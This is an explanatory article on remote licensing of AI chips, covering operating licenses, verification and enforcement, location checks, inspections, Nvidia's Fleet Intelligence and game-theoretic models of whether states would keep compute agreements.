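# AI chip licensing: using remote permission to link verification with enforcement

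## What it means to license a chip remotely

Remote chip licensing is a proposed way to control the use of AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A chip built for it would run at full performance only while it held a current operating license, a signed digital message that lets that particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. The authorizer, which signs the licenses, might be the chip's manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states. It could slow or stop a chip remotely by declining to sign the next license. Researchers set out the idea in detail in 2024, mostly with US export controls in mind.

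Suppose a company in Malaysia has imported American AI chips with this lock on them, and one chip's license is about to run out. The license allowed a quadrillion clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock, which lasts just under six days at two billion ticks a second. That allowance comes from the sample license in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a technical design for the scheme. A meter on the chip counts the allowance down, and at zero the chip halts. The company needs another license to keep the chip running, and can avoid downtime by applying early. It sends the authorizer the chip's identity number and, if asked, a statement of who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. If the authorizer is satisfied, it returns a new license. Otherwise it sends nothing, and in Petrie's design the chip then does no work at all. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues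 (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also describe a milder version in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity, which engineers call throttling.

### Checking and enforcing

Renewal combines verification and enforcement, which different people usually handle. Verification is checking whether a chip's owner is following a rule. Enforcement is preventing a violation or imposing a consequence for it. If the rule in the Malaysian case is that the chips must stay in the country, an inspector who visits the data center and counts them is verifying. So is an engineer who estimates a chip's distance by timing a signal to it and back.

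Neither of them changes what the chip can do. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), says location checks give export-control officials leads to follow and raise smugglers' costs. A smuggled chip keeps working while officials follow the lead. There could be many leads, since Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

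Operating licenses attach a consequence to failing a check. In Petrie's example, a regulator finds chips missing during a random inspection and stops issuing licenses for them. Their existing licenses then run out, wherever the chips are. This is called compliance-locking, which means making a chip refuse or limit work unless someone has confirmed compliance.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes verification from enforcement. In verification, a chip's user makes claims about what the chip is doing that another party can test, such as how much computation a training run used or which dataset. A trusted execution environment, a walled-off area of the processor, can supply the proof without exposing the user's data. The paper's enforcement mechanism is the "operating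 license", which the authorizer would withhold from an owner found to have acquired the chip in breach of an export control agreement, or from a user who refuses a verification process that the law requires. Refusal is the more interesting ground because the authorizer can act on it without knowing anything about what the chip has been doing.

Verification and enforcement can exist without each other. A manufacturer could renew licenses for anyone who pays and check nothing, and officials can check chips that have no lock. The lock also doesn't improve the evidence used to decide renewals. In Petrie's design, details of owner, purpose and location are an optional part of the application, and a smuggler who lies convincingly will get a renewal. But the lock forces the smuggler to keep up the lie at every renewal, whereas without it, getting the chips across a border once is enough.

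### Operating licenses and other permissions

An export license is a government's legal permission to ship a controlled item abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules requiring companies to have one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Revoking an export license has no effect on chips that have already arrived. An operating license is a file that the chip itself reads. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as unrelated to export approvals, but a government could link the two. As an early step, CNAS suggests updating the software on exported chips so that they need an operating license linked to the terms of the export license, at least for destinations where the risk of diversion is high. A company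 exporting chips to Malaysia would then need an export license once, before shipping them, and the importer would need operating licenses for as long as it used the chips.

The closest everyday equivalent is the product key that unlocks proprietary software, a comparison CNAS also makes. But someone without a software license can run a different program on the same machine, whereas a chip without an operating license does little or nothing, whatever the program. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial example in hardware, Intel On Demand, under which customers had to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor. The condition was payment, so Intel did not need to ask what the customer was doing.

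A licensed chip stops unless a message arrives, so an owner who blocks messages ensures that it stops. For a designer, this is the most important difference from a remote "off" command, which an owner can block by unplugging the network cable beforehand. The meter, the record of the allowance and the check are all on the chip, so nobody outside has to act when the allowance runs out. A prepaid electricity meter works on the same principle.

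This is why researchers call the scheme offline licensing. The chip checks operating licenses itself and needs no constant network connection, though its owner still communicates with the authorizer. Some data centers deliberately isolate their chips from outside networks, and Petrie proposes that their owners collect the chips' identity numbers and apply by email or through a web portal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes the option of delivering the license on physical media. Petrie thinks that owners would probably prefer this to giving a regulator remote access to their machines, which an off command would more or less require.

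The drawback of licensing is that enforcement can be delayed. An authorizer that learns on the second day of a six-day license that the chips have moved must wait for the license to run out, and longer if the owner has saved up spare licenses. Shorter licenses reduce the delay but require more frequent applications. An owner with something to hide can also still benefit from disconnecting a chip, because it will stop on schedule but the authorizer will have less evidence of what it did before then.

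### How a chip recognizes a genuine license

Because an isolated chip can't contact the authorizer, it checks a license's digital signature to determine whether the license is real. The authorizer holds a pair of matching numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret, but anyone can know the public key, and every chip stores a copy. To sign a license, the authorizer runs the license text and the private key through a mathematical procedure that produces another number, the signature. The chip runs the text, the signature and the public key through a companion procedure, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that text. If an owner adds a few zeros to the allowance, the check fails and the chip rejects the license.

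The license therefore does not have to be secret. It names one chip and carries its own serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice. But the scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, since anyone who stole it or worked it out could make licenses that every chip would accept.

A signature protects the message but not the program that checks it. In Petrie's design, that program is part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. An owner who could install firmware without the check would need no license. Secure boot prevents this by letting a chip start only with firmware that an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed. However, secure boot alone would still accept firmware that the manufacturer signed and released before it introduced licensing. Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to these older versions.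 A counter that can only go up stores the lowest version number the chip will accept.

The remote authorizer also needs to know that the owner has installed the new firmware and raised the counter. The chip can provide this evidence through attestation, a report about its identity or state signed with a private key held in the chip. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, one for each chip it has made, which the authorizer can use to confirm that a report came from the chip in question. Attestation can therefore supply some of the evidence needed for renewal, but a truthful report about firmware does not establish where the chip is or whether its owner has described a training run honestly.

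Someone with physical access to the chip can still attack it, for example by interfering with the wires that feed the meter. Tamper-proof hardware prevents such interference from succeeding. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows that interference occurred, is easier to build but helps only if somebody inspects the chip. CNAS therefore pairs tamper-evident hardware with occasional physical inspections and treats tamper-proofing as a later goal that would reduce the need for them. In 2024, it estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

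### Where the proposal came from

In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export rules on advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same document, it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train large AI models "with capabilities of concern". BIS could then exempt chips with such a limit from the controls.

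BIS's own example was a product containing up to, say, 256 AI processors with fast connections among themselves, but with a cap of one gigabyte per second on traffic with anything outside. The cap would prevent a buyer from usefully joining many of these products together. This example did not involve renewable permission, but BIS also invited other hardware-based proposals and asked how long they would take, what they would cost and whether anyone would want the resulting chips.

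The CNAS study and a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, followed in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues credit Kulp's group with proposing licensing as a mechanism for AI governance and with dividing it into licenses, meters and throttling. In February the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, responded to the Commerce Department. Its *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) suggested hardware that would need remote approval once it formed part of a sufficiently large or well-connected cluster, and an authority that would allocate computing cycles for large training runs. By April Petrie had reduced the idea to a minimal version that manufacturers might add to existing chips through a firmware update. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

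BIS was offering to let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls had put out of reach if they accepted a technical limit. The purpose has since widened, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes much the same lock as a pause button, which governments or an international body could use to halt large-scale AI development on chips already in place. The politics surely differ, because a chipmaker has an obvious reason to want a lock that opens a market and much less reason to want one that might shut down its existing customers.

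### What is on chips in late 2026

Many of the parts needed for remote licensing are already in use. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the necessary functionality. Apple uses it to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, an AI chip already on sale when Petrie wrote, lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 has the features his design most needs, though he could not tell whether it has enough protected memory to keep a record of used licenses. These existing features may not be secure enough for licensing, because manufacturers mostly built them to protect a chip's owner against outsiders. Under a licensing scheme, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the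 chip and plenty of time.

Verification has moved fastest. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. He meant approval to buy chips, not to run those already installed. The Chip Security Act, which the Senate may add to the annual defense bill, also concerns tracking where chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

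As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any chipmaker has sold an AI chip that needs an operating license, so that it stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on the subject as "nascent". Perhaps the closest thing to a demonstration is a project by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, which Chaudhry and Klein describe. It let the owner of an AI model lend it to someone else, meter its use on the borrower's machine, and switch it off there. The system locked the model rather than the chip and ran on ordinary Intel processors. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that slow performance and known hardware attacks kept it from being ready for use.

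## Deciding whether a failed check should stop the chip

A company that fails a check might face a fine or lose the right to buy more chips, and a state might face sanctions. Compliance-locking could also stop the chips themselves. The case for it is strongest against smugglers and others whom ordinary penalties don't deter. It is weaker between rival states, because each would have to worry that the other had secretly defeated the lock on its own chips.

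A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed device that seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can report on the chip's work or block it. Because the device can do both, states that had agreed on the hardware would still have to decide whether a violation should stop the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement between states, one that relies on verification and one that relies on rules the chips enforce automatically. It treats operating licenses as a possible supplement to either.

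### Three ways to respond to a violation

Suppose two rival blocs of states, A and B, agree that nobody will train an AI model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. A then starts a forbidden training run.

Under a verification-based agreement, the chips run anything their owners want. A and B use them to prove to each other that they are keeping the rule, and if A's proofs stop or reveal a violation, B has to respond by other means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. All of these hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would keep A complying. B can act without anyone's permission. Its quickest response is to stop complying too, and nothing in its chips prevents it from doing so at once.

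If the chips enforce the rule automatically, A's training run doesn't start, and nobody has to detect it or decide how to respond. People act only when the rules change, and the chips accept new rules only if all or a large share of the participating states have signed them. A therefore can't quit overnight. It could build new chips without the lock, but that would take time, giving B a chance to react. The danger is that A gets around the lock on its existing chips. The rule would still bind B's chips until B defeated its own lock or A agreed to sign a change.

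Automatic rules also have to be simple enough for a chip to apply. A chip may be able to detect that a training run is too large, but it can't determine why somebody is searching a program for security flaws, since the work is the same whether the person means to fix or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips will soon be able to determine on their own whether a computation is dangerous. They suggest a compromise in which chips block a few kinds of training outright and states verify the rest.

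With operating licenses, an authority decides case by case whether to stop a chip. Aarne and Petrie call this discretionary enforcement, because the authority can restrict a particular owner's chips for reasons that weren't programmed into them. It can act as soon as it learns of a violation, though the chips keep working until their current licenses expire. If each bloc licenses its own chips, A will keep licensing the forbidden run. If A's chips need licenses signed by B, B can stop the run, but it can also stop A's other work whenever the two are in a dispute. Aarne and Petrie see some value in giving each bloc such a veto, because a bloc that was falling behind in AI could threaten a shutdown to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

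Automatic rules and licenses overlap in practice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the second processor block the chip unless its owner regularly installs a firmware update, perhaps every three months. This keeps everyone on the latest rules, but it also works like an operating license that covers every chip at once, because all the chips stop if the states can't agree on the next update. Aarne and Petrie would avoid such a shutdown by letting some fraction of the states extend the life of the old version.

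### What a lock adds

Penalties work only on people who fear them and are within the authorities' reach. Petrie and colleagues argue for automatic enforcement on the grounds that terrorist organizations may be indifferent to punishment and powerful states may be able to resist it. A smuggler who has already moved chips out of the authorities' reach can refuse verification without being punished. A lock on the chips doesn't depend on the smuggler's cooperation if it resists tampering.

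It also makes stolen chips less valuable. Black-market buyers would presumably pay much less for chips that might stop working within days of the theft being discovered. A lot of computing power is at stake, since Tavenner equates the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. In the United States, Representative Bill Foster has proposed both location checks and licenses that need periodic renewal, according to FAR.AI's conference summary, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*.

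How much a lock achieves depends on how many chips have it. Locking the chips that smugglers are likely to divert may be enough to make smuggling less profitable. A safety rule for training large models is harder to enforce, because a developer willing to break it openly can move the work to chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore think locking only the chips in known training centers would add little to verification. Preventing forbidden training altogether would require locks on nearly all new data center chips, and states would still have to monitor the older ones.

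Licenses could also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government that has agreed to verify its AI work could report some chips as lost or stolen and move them to a hidden data center. Its rival couldn't easily prove that this was a lie, because chips really do go missing. The excuse is more plausible the more often this happens, and smuggling on the scale that Tavenner reports makes it quite plausible. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, the rival would have to accept the story or accuse the government of cheating.

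If the chips need licenses, the government can offer to cut off the missing ones. The government loses nothing by this if the chips really are lost. If it has hidden them, the chips will stop working when their licenses run out. Either way, the rival has less reason to worry, and an honest government has a way to restore confidence after a real theft.

However, the rival must be able to confirm that nobody is still signing licenses for the missing chips. A government that licensed its own chips could promise to stop and then continue in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting only a small, known group of the government's own chips approve license requests, while the rival monitors all communication with them. The rival would then know about every license but could not refuse one. It might still try to sabotage the approving chips, which would leave the government without licenses, so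 Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

The lock on the missing chips must also hold. A state that had planned their disappearance would probably have planned to attack the lock too, and it could do so in a hidden data center without inspectors finding out. Refusing licenses is therefore more reassuring when the suspected holders are ordinary thieves than when the suspect is a well-equipped government.

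### Abuse, mistakes and shared weaknesses

Verification alone gives governments little new power over chip users. In Aarne and Petrie's version, users always know what they are proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. An authority that can withhold licenses from particular owners has much more power, and could use it against a political opponent or a foreign competitor.

Governments can already cut off access to AI by other means. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American AI models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, rather than for technical or business reasons. The episode involved models, not chips, but it shows that one government's decision can affect users worldwide. Refusing an operating license could stop everything on a customer's chips, including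 work unrelated to the dispute.

Designers can limit this power by requiring several states to agree before a chip stops, or by always letting small groups of chips run. They could also use a lock that lets a chip work only when it is close to an approved server. Whoever runs the servers could then decide where chips work but could not single out one customer's chips among others in the same place. This protects individual customers better than licensing does, but it is less useful against a customer who breaks the rules without moving the chips.

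Even an honest authority can make mistakes, because a failed check is not always a violation. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start by asking for clarification and investigating. If that isn't enough, it could demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty. Licensing can allow for this if the authorizer issues short licenses while it investigates. If chips instead stopped automatically after any failed check, a broken sensor could shut down a hospital's AI service. Refusal to cooperate is easier to handle, since an agreement can define it as a violation in itself.

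A lock also adds less assurance than a fully independent safeguard would. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, so that if one fails, another will still detect cheating: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Compliance-locking would help with hidden data centers, because even chips that inspectors never found would not run forbidden work. But this applies only to chips that have the lock. States would first have to find the factories that could make chips without it, and perhaps the older chips already in use. They would probably do this with satellite images, intelligence and informants, the same methods they would need to look for hidden data centers if there were no lock. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude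 that compliance-locking is only partly independent of the other methods.

The lock may also share weaknesses with the evidence. Baker and colleagues describe one version in which the verifier renews a chip's license after examining its workload certificates, which are signed records of the code and data the chip used. Both the certificates and the lock depend on secure boot. An owner who defeated secure boot might be able to both forge the certificates and ignore the license, so a designer shouldn't count the certificates and the lock as independent protections.

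Once the lock is in place, people may be tempted to give up other checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a mature system of automatic rules might allow most AI chips to go largely untracked and uninspected, which would save money and intrude less on owners. But if someone defeated the lock, there would be fewer other ways to find out.

### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether states would keep an agreement. The two players are rival states or blocs, so the model does not apply to smugglers, who are not parties to the agreement. Each player can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead in AI. When one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too. They then race until one of them wins or a catastrophe, such as a war between great powers or a loss of control over AI, ruins both.

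The model gives keeping the agreement a value of 1, on the assumption that it preserves the current balance of power and avoids the major risks. Winning the race has a value of W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it doesn't, then the expected value of cheating first is

W × (1 − c) × p

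The other player's expected value is W × (1 − c) × (1 − p). Neither player gains by cheating first if the value of doing so is less than 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and the first to cheat wins 75% of the time. Cheating is then worth 1.125 × (1 − c), where c is the risk of catastrophe, so keeping the agreement is better once c exceeds about 11%. Aarne and Petrie's main text gives 10% because of rounding. In their appendix, they assume a 10% risk and find that the agreement is stable if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%, rounded to 75% in the main text. With exactly 75% and 10%, cheating is worth 1.0125, slightly more than keeping the agreement.

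The main text also has an inequality backwards. It assumes that states value winning at least 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power. This should be at most 1.5 times, as in the appendix, because a state that would gain more by winning has more reason to cheat. The table uses the formula to give the risk of catastrophe above which a state does better by keeping the agreement, for several values of W and p.

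| Value of winning (W) | First cheater wins 50% of the time | First cheater wins 75% of the time | First cheater wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |

The appendix also has a mistake in its rule for when cooperation is the better choice no matter how likely the first cheater is to win. It puts the threshold at a catastrophe risk of 1/W, where W is the value of winning, but the formula gives 1 − 1/W. The two are equal only when W is 2. If W is 4, the agreement is safe under the appendix's rule at any risk above 25%, but the formula requires a risk above 75%.

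The model's encouraging result depends heavily on its assumption that winning is worth 1.5, a guess that Aarne and Petrie chose as a compromise. Winning is worth little more than 1 if states mostly want to keep what they have, and between 2 and 10 if they value each additional territory or resource as much as the last. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that cheating becomes extremely tempting at 2 or more unless the risk of catastrophe is also much higher.

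For the 10% risk, Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey in which the median respondent, among 2,778 machine learning researchers, gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and that the researchers probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. That seems reasonable, but a government's decision to cheat would depend on its own estimate of the risk, which might be much lower. Aarne and Petrie reply, in effect, that governments that saw little risk would not have signed an agreement.

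The model also treats losing the race as equal to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather submit to a human rival than have AI destroy it. Correcting this makes cheating more attractive, because a cheater who loses still has something left. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, while winning was still worth 1.5 and the first cheater still won 75% of the time, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17% for the agreement to hold.

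It may be harder to get the leading state to sign than to stop it from cheating later. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, as they assume, racing is worth 1.08 to that state, more than the agreement's 1. The risk would have to exceed about 17% for the agreement to be worth more. Otherwise the weaker side would have to offer the leader concessions, which Aarne and Petrie also propose.

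### Why verification alone may be more stable

A chip lock affects this calculation mainly by changing how much of a head start a cheater gains. If two evenly matched sides start racing at the same moment, each wins half the time. With Aarne and Petrie's values, each side's expected payoff is then only 0.675, so both would prefer an agreement worth 1. Cheating becomes attractive when it gives one side a long enough lead before the other responds.

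Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would often be more stable than automatic rules, even though it makes a violation easier to commit. If B quickly detects A's forbidden training run, B can start its own, and A's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Under automatic rules, A might spend years secretly learning to defeat the lock. When B finds out, B still has to free its own chips, and A's lead grows in the meantime. If that raised A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and winning was worth 1.5, the agreement would hold only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 26%.

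The size of the lead would depend on how A defeated the lock. If A had to open and alter each chip by hand, progress would be slow and B might notice. With a flaw in the firmware, A could free a large number of chips at once. A could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving B's chips restricted while its own were not. If the chips also needed regular updates signed by A to keep running, A could shut B's chips down by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could lead important states to reject automatic rules. The same concern applies to operating licenses if each side's chips need the other's signature.

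Verification alone has a different weakness. Both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, they can switch to forbidden work immediately, and the race may be faster and more dangerous than it would have been with a lock. In the model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, because a higher risk of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. Nuclear deterrence relies on similar reasoning. That reasoning is less reassuring if a government underestimates the danger or the agreement collapses by accident.

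Aarne and Petrie favor automatic rules in one case, where even a brief, large-scale violation could cause a catastrophe or give a state a decisive advantage. B's response would then come too late to prevent the damage. If verification worked almost in real time, A would have to do either within perhaps hours. In April 2025, they did not find this particularly plausible. A designer who expects AI to make such a rapid breakthrough possible has a much stronger reason to put the rule in the chip and accept the risk that one side will defeat it first.

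## Choosing the evidence required for renewal

An authorizer that renews licenses only for compliant owners has to decide what evidence of compliance to require. It could accept an entry in a register, send someone to count the chips, time a signal to each chip to estimate its location, or ask for a signed record of what each chip has computed. A register requires little more than paperwork but provides the least information. Signed records of computation would provide the most, but engineers can't yet make them reliable.

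The evidence required also depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that if states agreed only to cap the computing power each may own, a verifier would have to find all the chips but could ignore what they were doing. Under a limit on the size of training runs, the verifier would need evidence of how chips are used, because it can infer almost nothing about what a chip is training from its owner and location.

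### Registered ownership

The simplest condition is that the applicant matches the chip's registered owner and isn't a barred buyer. A match proves that the application is consistent with the register, but not that the owner still has the chip or that the named company is the one in control.

The register would have to follow each chip through several sales. Server makers, distributors and resellers may all handle a chip before its user receives it, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that smugglers can exploit each sale. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The notice requirement needs no new hardware, so a government could start quickly, but chips that had already changed hands several times would be harder to register.

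Company names are weak evidence because buyers can use them to conceal who they are. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the corporate ownership behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. If an authorizer needs an investigation like this to learn who controls an applicant, it can't rely on a form for that information.

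Exporters can do some of this work with software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers such searches effective for screening buyers before a sale but unsuitable for monitoring them afterward. An authorizer could repeat the search at every renewal, but would find only changes that appear in public records. Avellar also suggests comparing a customer's declared use of the chips with its known line of business. This would expose a furniture importer that claimed to be training language models, but would not detect an AI company training a model it was not allowed to train.

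### Physical inspection

An inspector can establish that the registered chips exist and are where the owner says they are, which matters even when the registered owner is genuine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. A register would list Megaspeed as the owner whether or not the chips were there, but a count would reveal any that were missing.

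The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. If the inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one of them is missing is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the owner can't predict the selection. Each chip should also sign a fresh challenge with its private key, since a printed serial number is easy to copy onto another chip.

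A successful inspection is not evidence about the following week, or about what the chips compute. An authorizer that issues six-day licenses could not inspect before each renewal, so it would have to rely on one inspection for months of renewals and accept that chips might move between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using inspections, video cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. They would consider exempting people who own only a few chips.

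Inspections can be used now, and Nvidia already visits customers after delivery to check that products are where they are allowed to be. Labor limits how many visits are possible, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports, noting that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap. Private auditors could help, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage.

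### Location checks

A delay-based location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server measures the round-trip time and checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip's key. Since nobody can sign a number before receiving it, the chip can't reply early to seem closer.

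Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much nearer, because cables take indirect routes, and network equipment and signing take time. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so the cautious limit is 1,500 km if the owner might build a radio link.

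If a server in Kuala Lumpur requires a reply within 10 milliseconds, a chip that passes is not in mainland China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds by fiber or nearly 13 by radio. The chip may well be in Singapore, though, which is only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. The test is therefore precise enough to enforce a rule that chips must stay out of China, but not a rule that they must stay in Malaysia. More servers or a shorter time limit would narrow the area, but a shorter limit would also fail more honest owners with slow connections.

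A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one. It may mean that the chip is in China, or that the data center's traffic was routed through Tokyo. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes the method as a way to "rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. An authorizer can safely count a fast reply toward renewal, but it shouldn't treat a slow one as proof of smuggling.

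*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), preferred delay-based checks to satellite positioning. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data center walls well and are easy to fake. A smuggler could still beat delay-based checks by extracting the chip's private key and installing it in a decoy near the server. The decoy would answer on time while the chip worked somewhere else.

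Location checks are also hard to combine with offline licensing, because a timed reply needs a live connection. The owner of an isolated data center would have to connect its chips briefly at each renewal or accept inspections instead. Avellar notes that the method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Even a perfect location check would not identify the chip's user. A processor in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. To distinguish these cases, the authorizer would need records of who had rented the chip.

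### CSET's assessment and the cost of location checks

The most thorough review so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judged each method by whether others could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether officials could repeat it. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on network connections were not secure enough, and some had other faults.

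In a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This strongly supports using delay-based checks for routine screening, but inspectors are still needed to find out why a chip failed a check. CSET recommends a central system of delay-based checks, with inspections to follow up leads.

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is less optimistic. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Location checks can still produce leads and raise smugglers' costs even if they are wrong about some chips. A rule that stopped every chip that failed a check would require far more accuracy.

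CSET's advice on organization would matter to an authorizer too. CSET wants one body to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, and to be responsible for reporting any that are missing. Otherwise, a reseller could pass the duty to track a chip on to its buyer. If policymakers require location verification, CSET would let each company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the methods it considered most suitable or keep the rule flexible.

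According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, using the kind of attestation that advanced chips already support. This shows that the basic technique works on cooperative hardware, but not yet that a system can handle millions of chips, some of whose owners want to deceive it.

### What Fleet Intelligence can establish

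Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest commercial tool to the evidence-gathering half of a license renewal. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. They install a small program on the computers that host the chips. According to Nvidia, the program streams measurements to a cloud service, which can also use attestation to compare a chip's state with the manufacturer's reference values. A chip that reports and passes attestation has provided good evidence of its identity.

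Its coverage has two important gaps. First, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't give the same assurance about those chips. Second, NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* explains that the service displays computers whose chips the customer has enrolled, and a smuggler has no reason to enroll any. The tool was optional until Nvidia decided to require it for some foreign cloud companies.

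The measurements include power use, how busy each chip is and how much data moves through its memory. They might help an analyst guess whether a group of chips is training a model or running a finished one. Baker and colleagues consider such high-level measurements too coarse to verify compliance with a rule against a specific kind of training, because many different jobs produce similar readings.

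Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Fleet Intelligence only observes chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips that turned up in China. If renewing an operating license required Fleet Intelligence's reports, a smuggler could no longer escape by never enrolling, because a chip that didn't report would not be renewed and its license would eventually expire. An authorizer might still prefer somebody other than Nvidia to collect the reports, because Nvidia has an obvious conflict of interest in checking its own customers. To avoid such conflicts, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks.

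### Proof of what the chip computed

None of this evidence would reveal a forbidden training run in a legitimate data center with a legitimate owner. To detect such a run, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates. One certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and training data, and another might confirm that a particular model produced some text.

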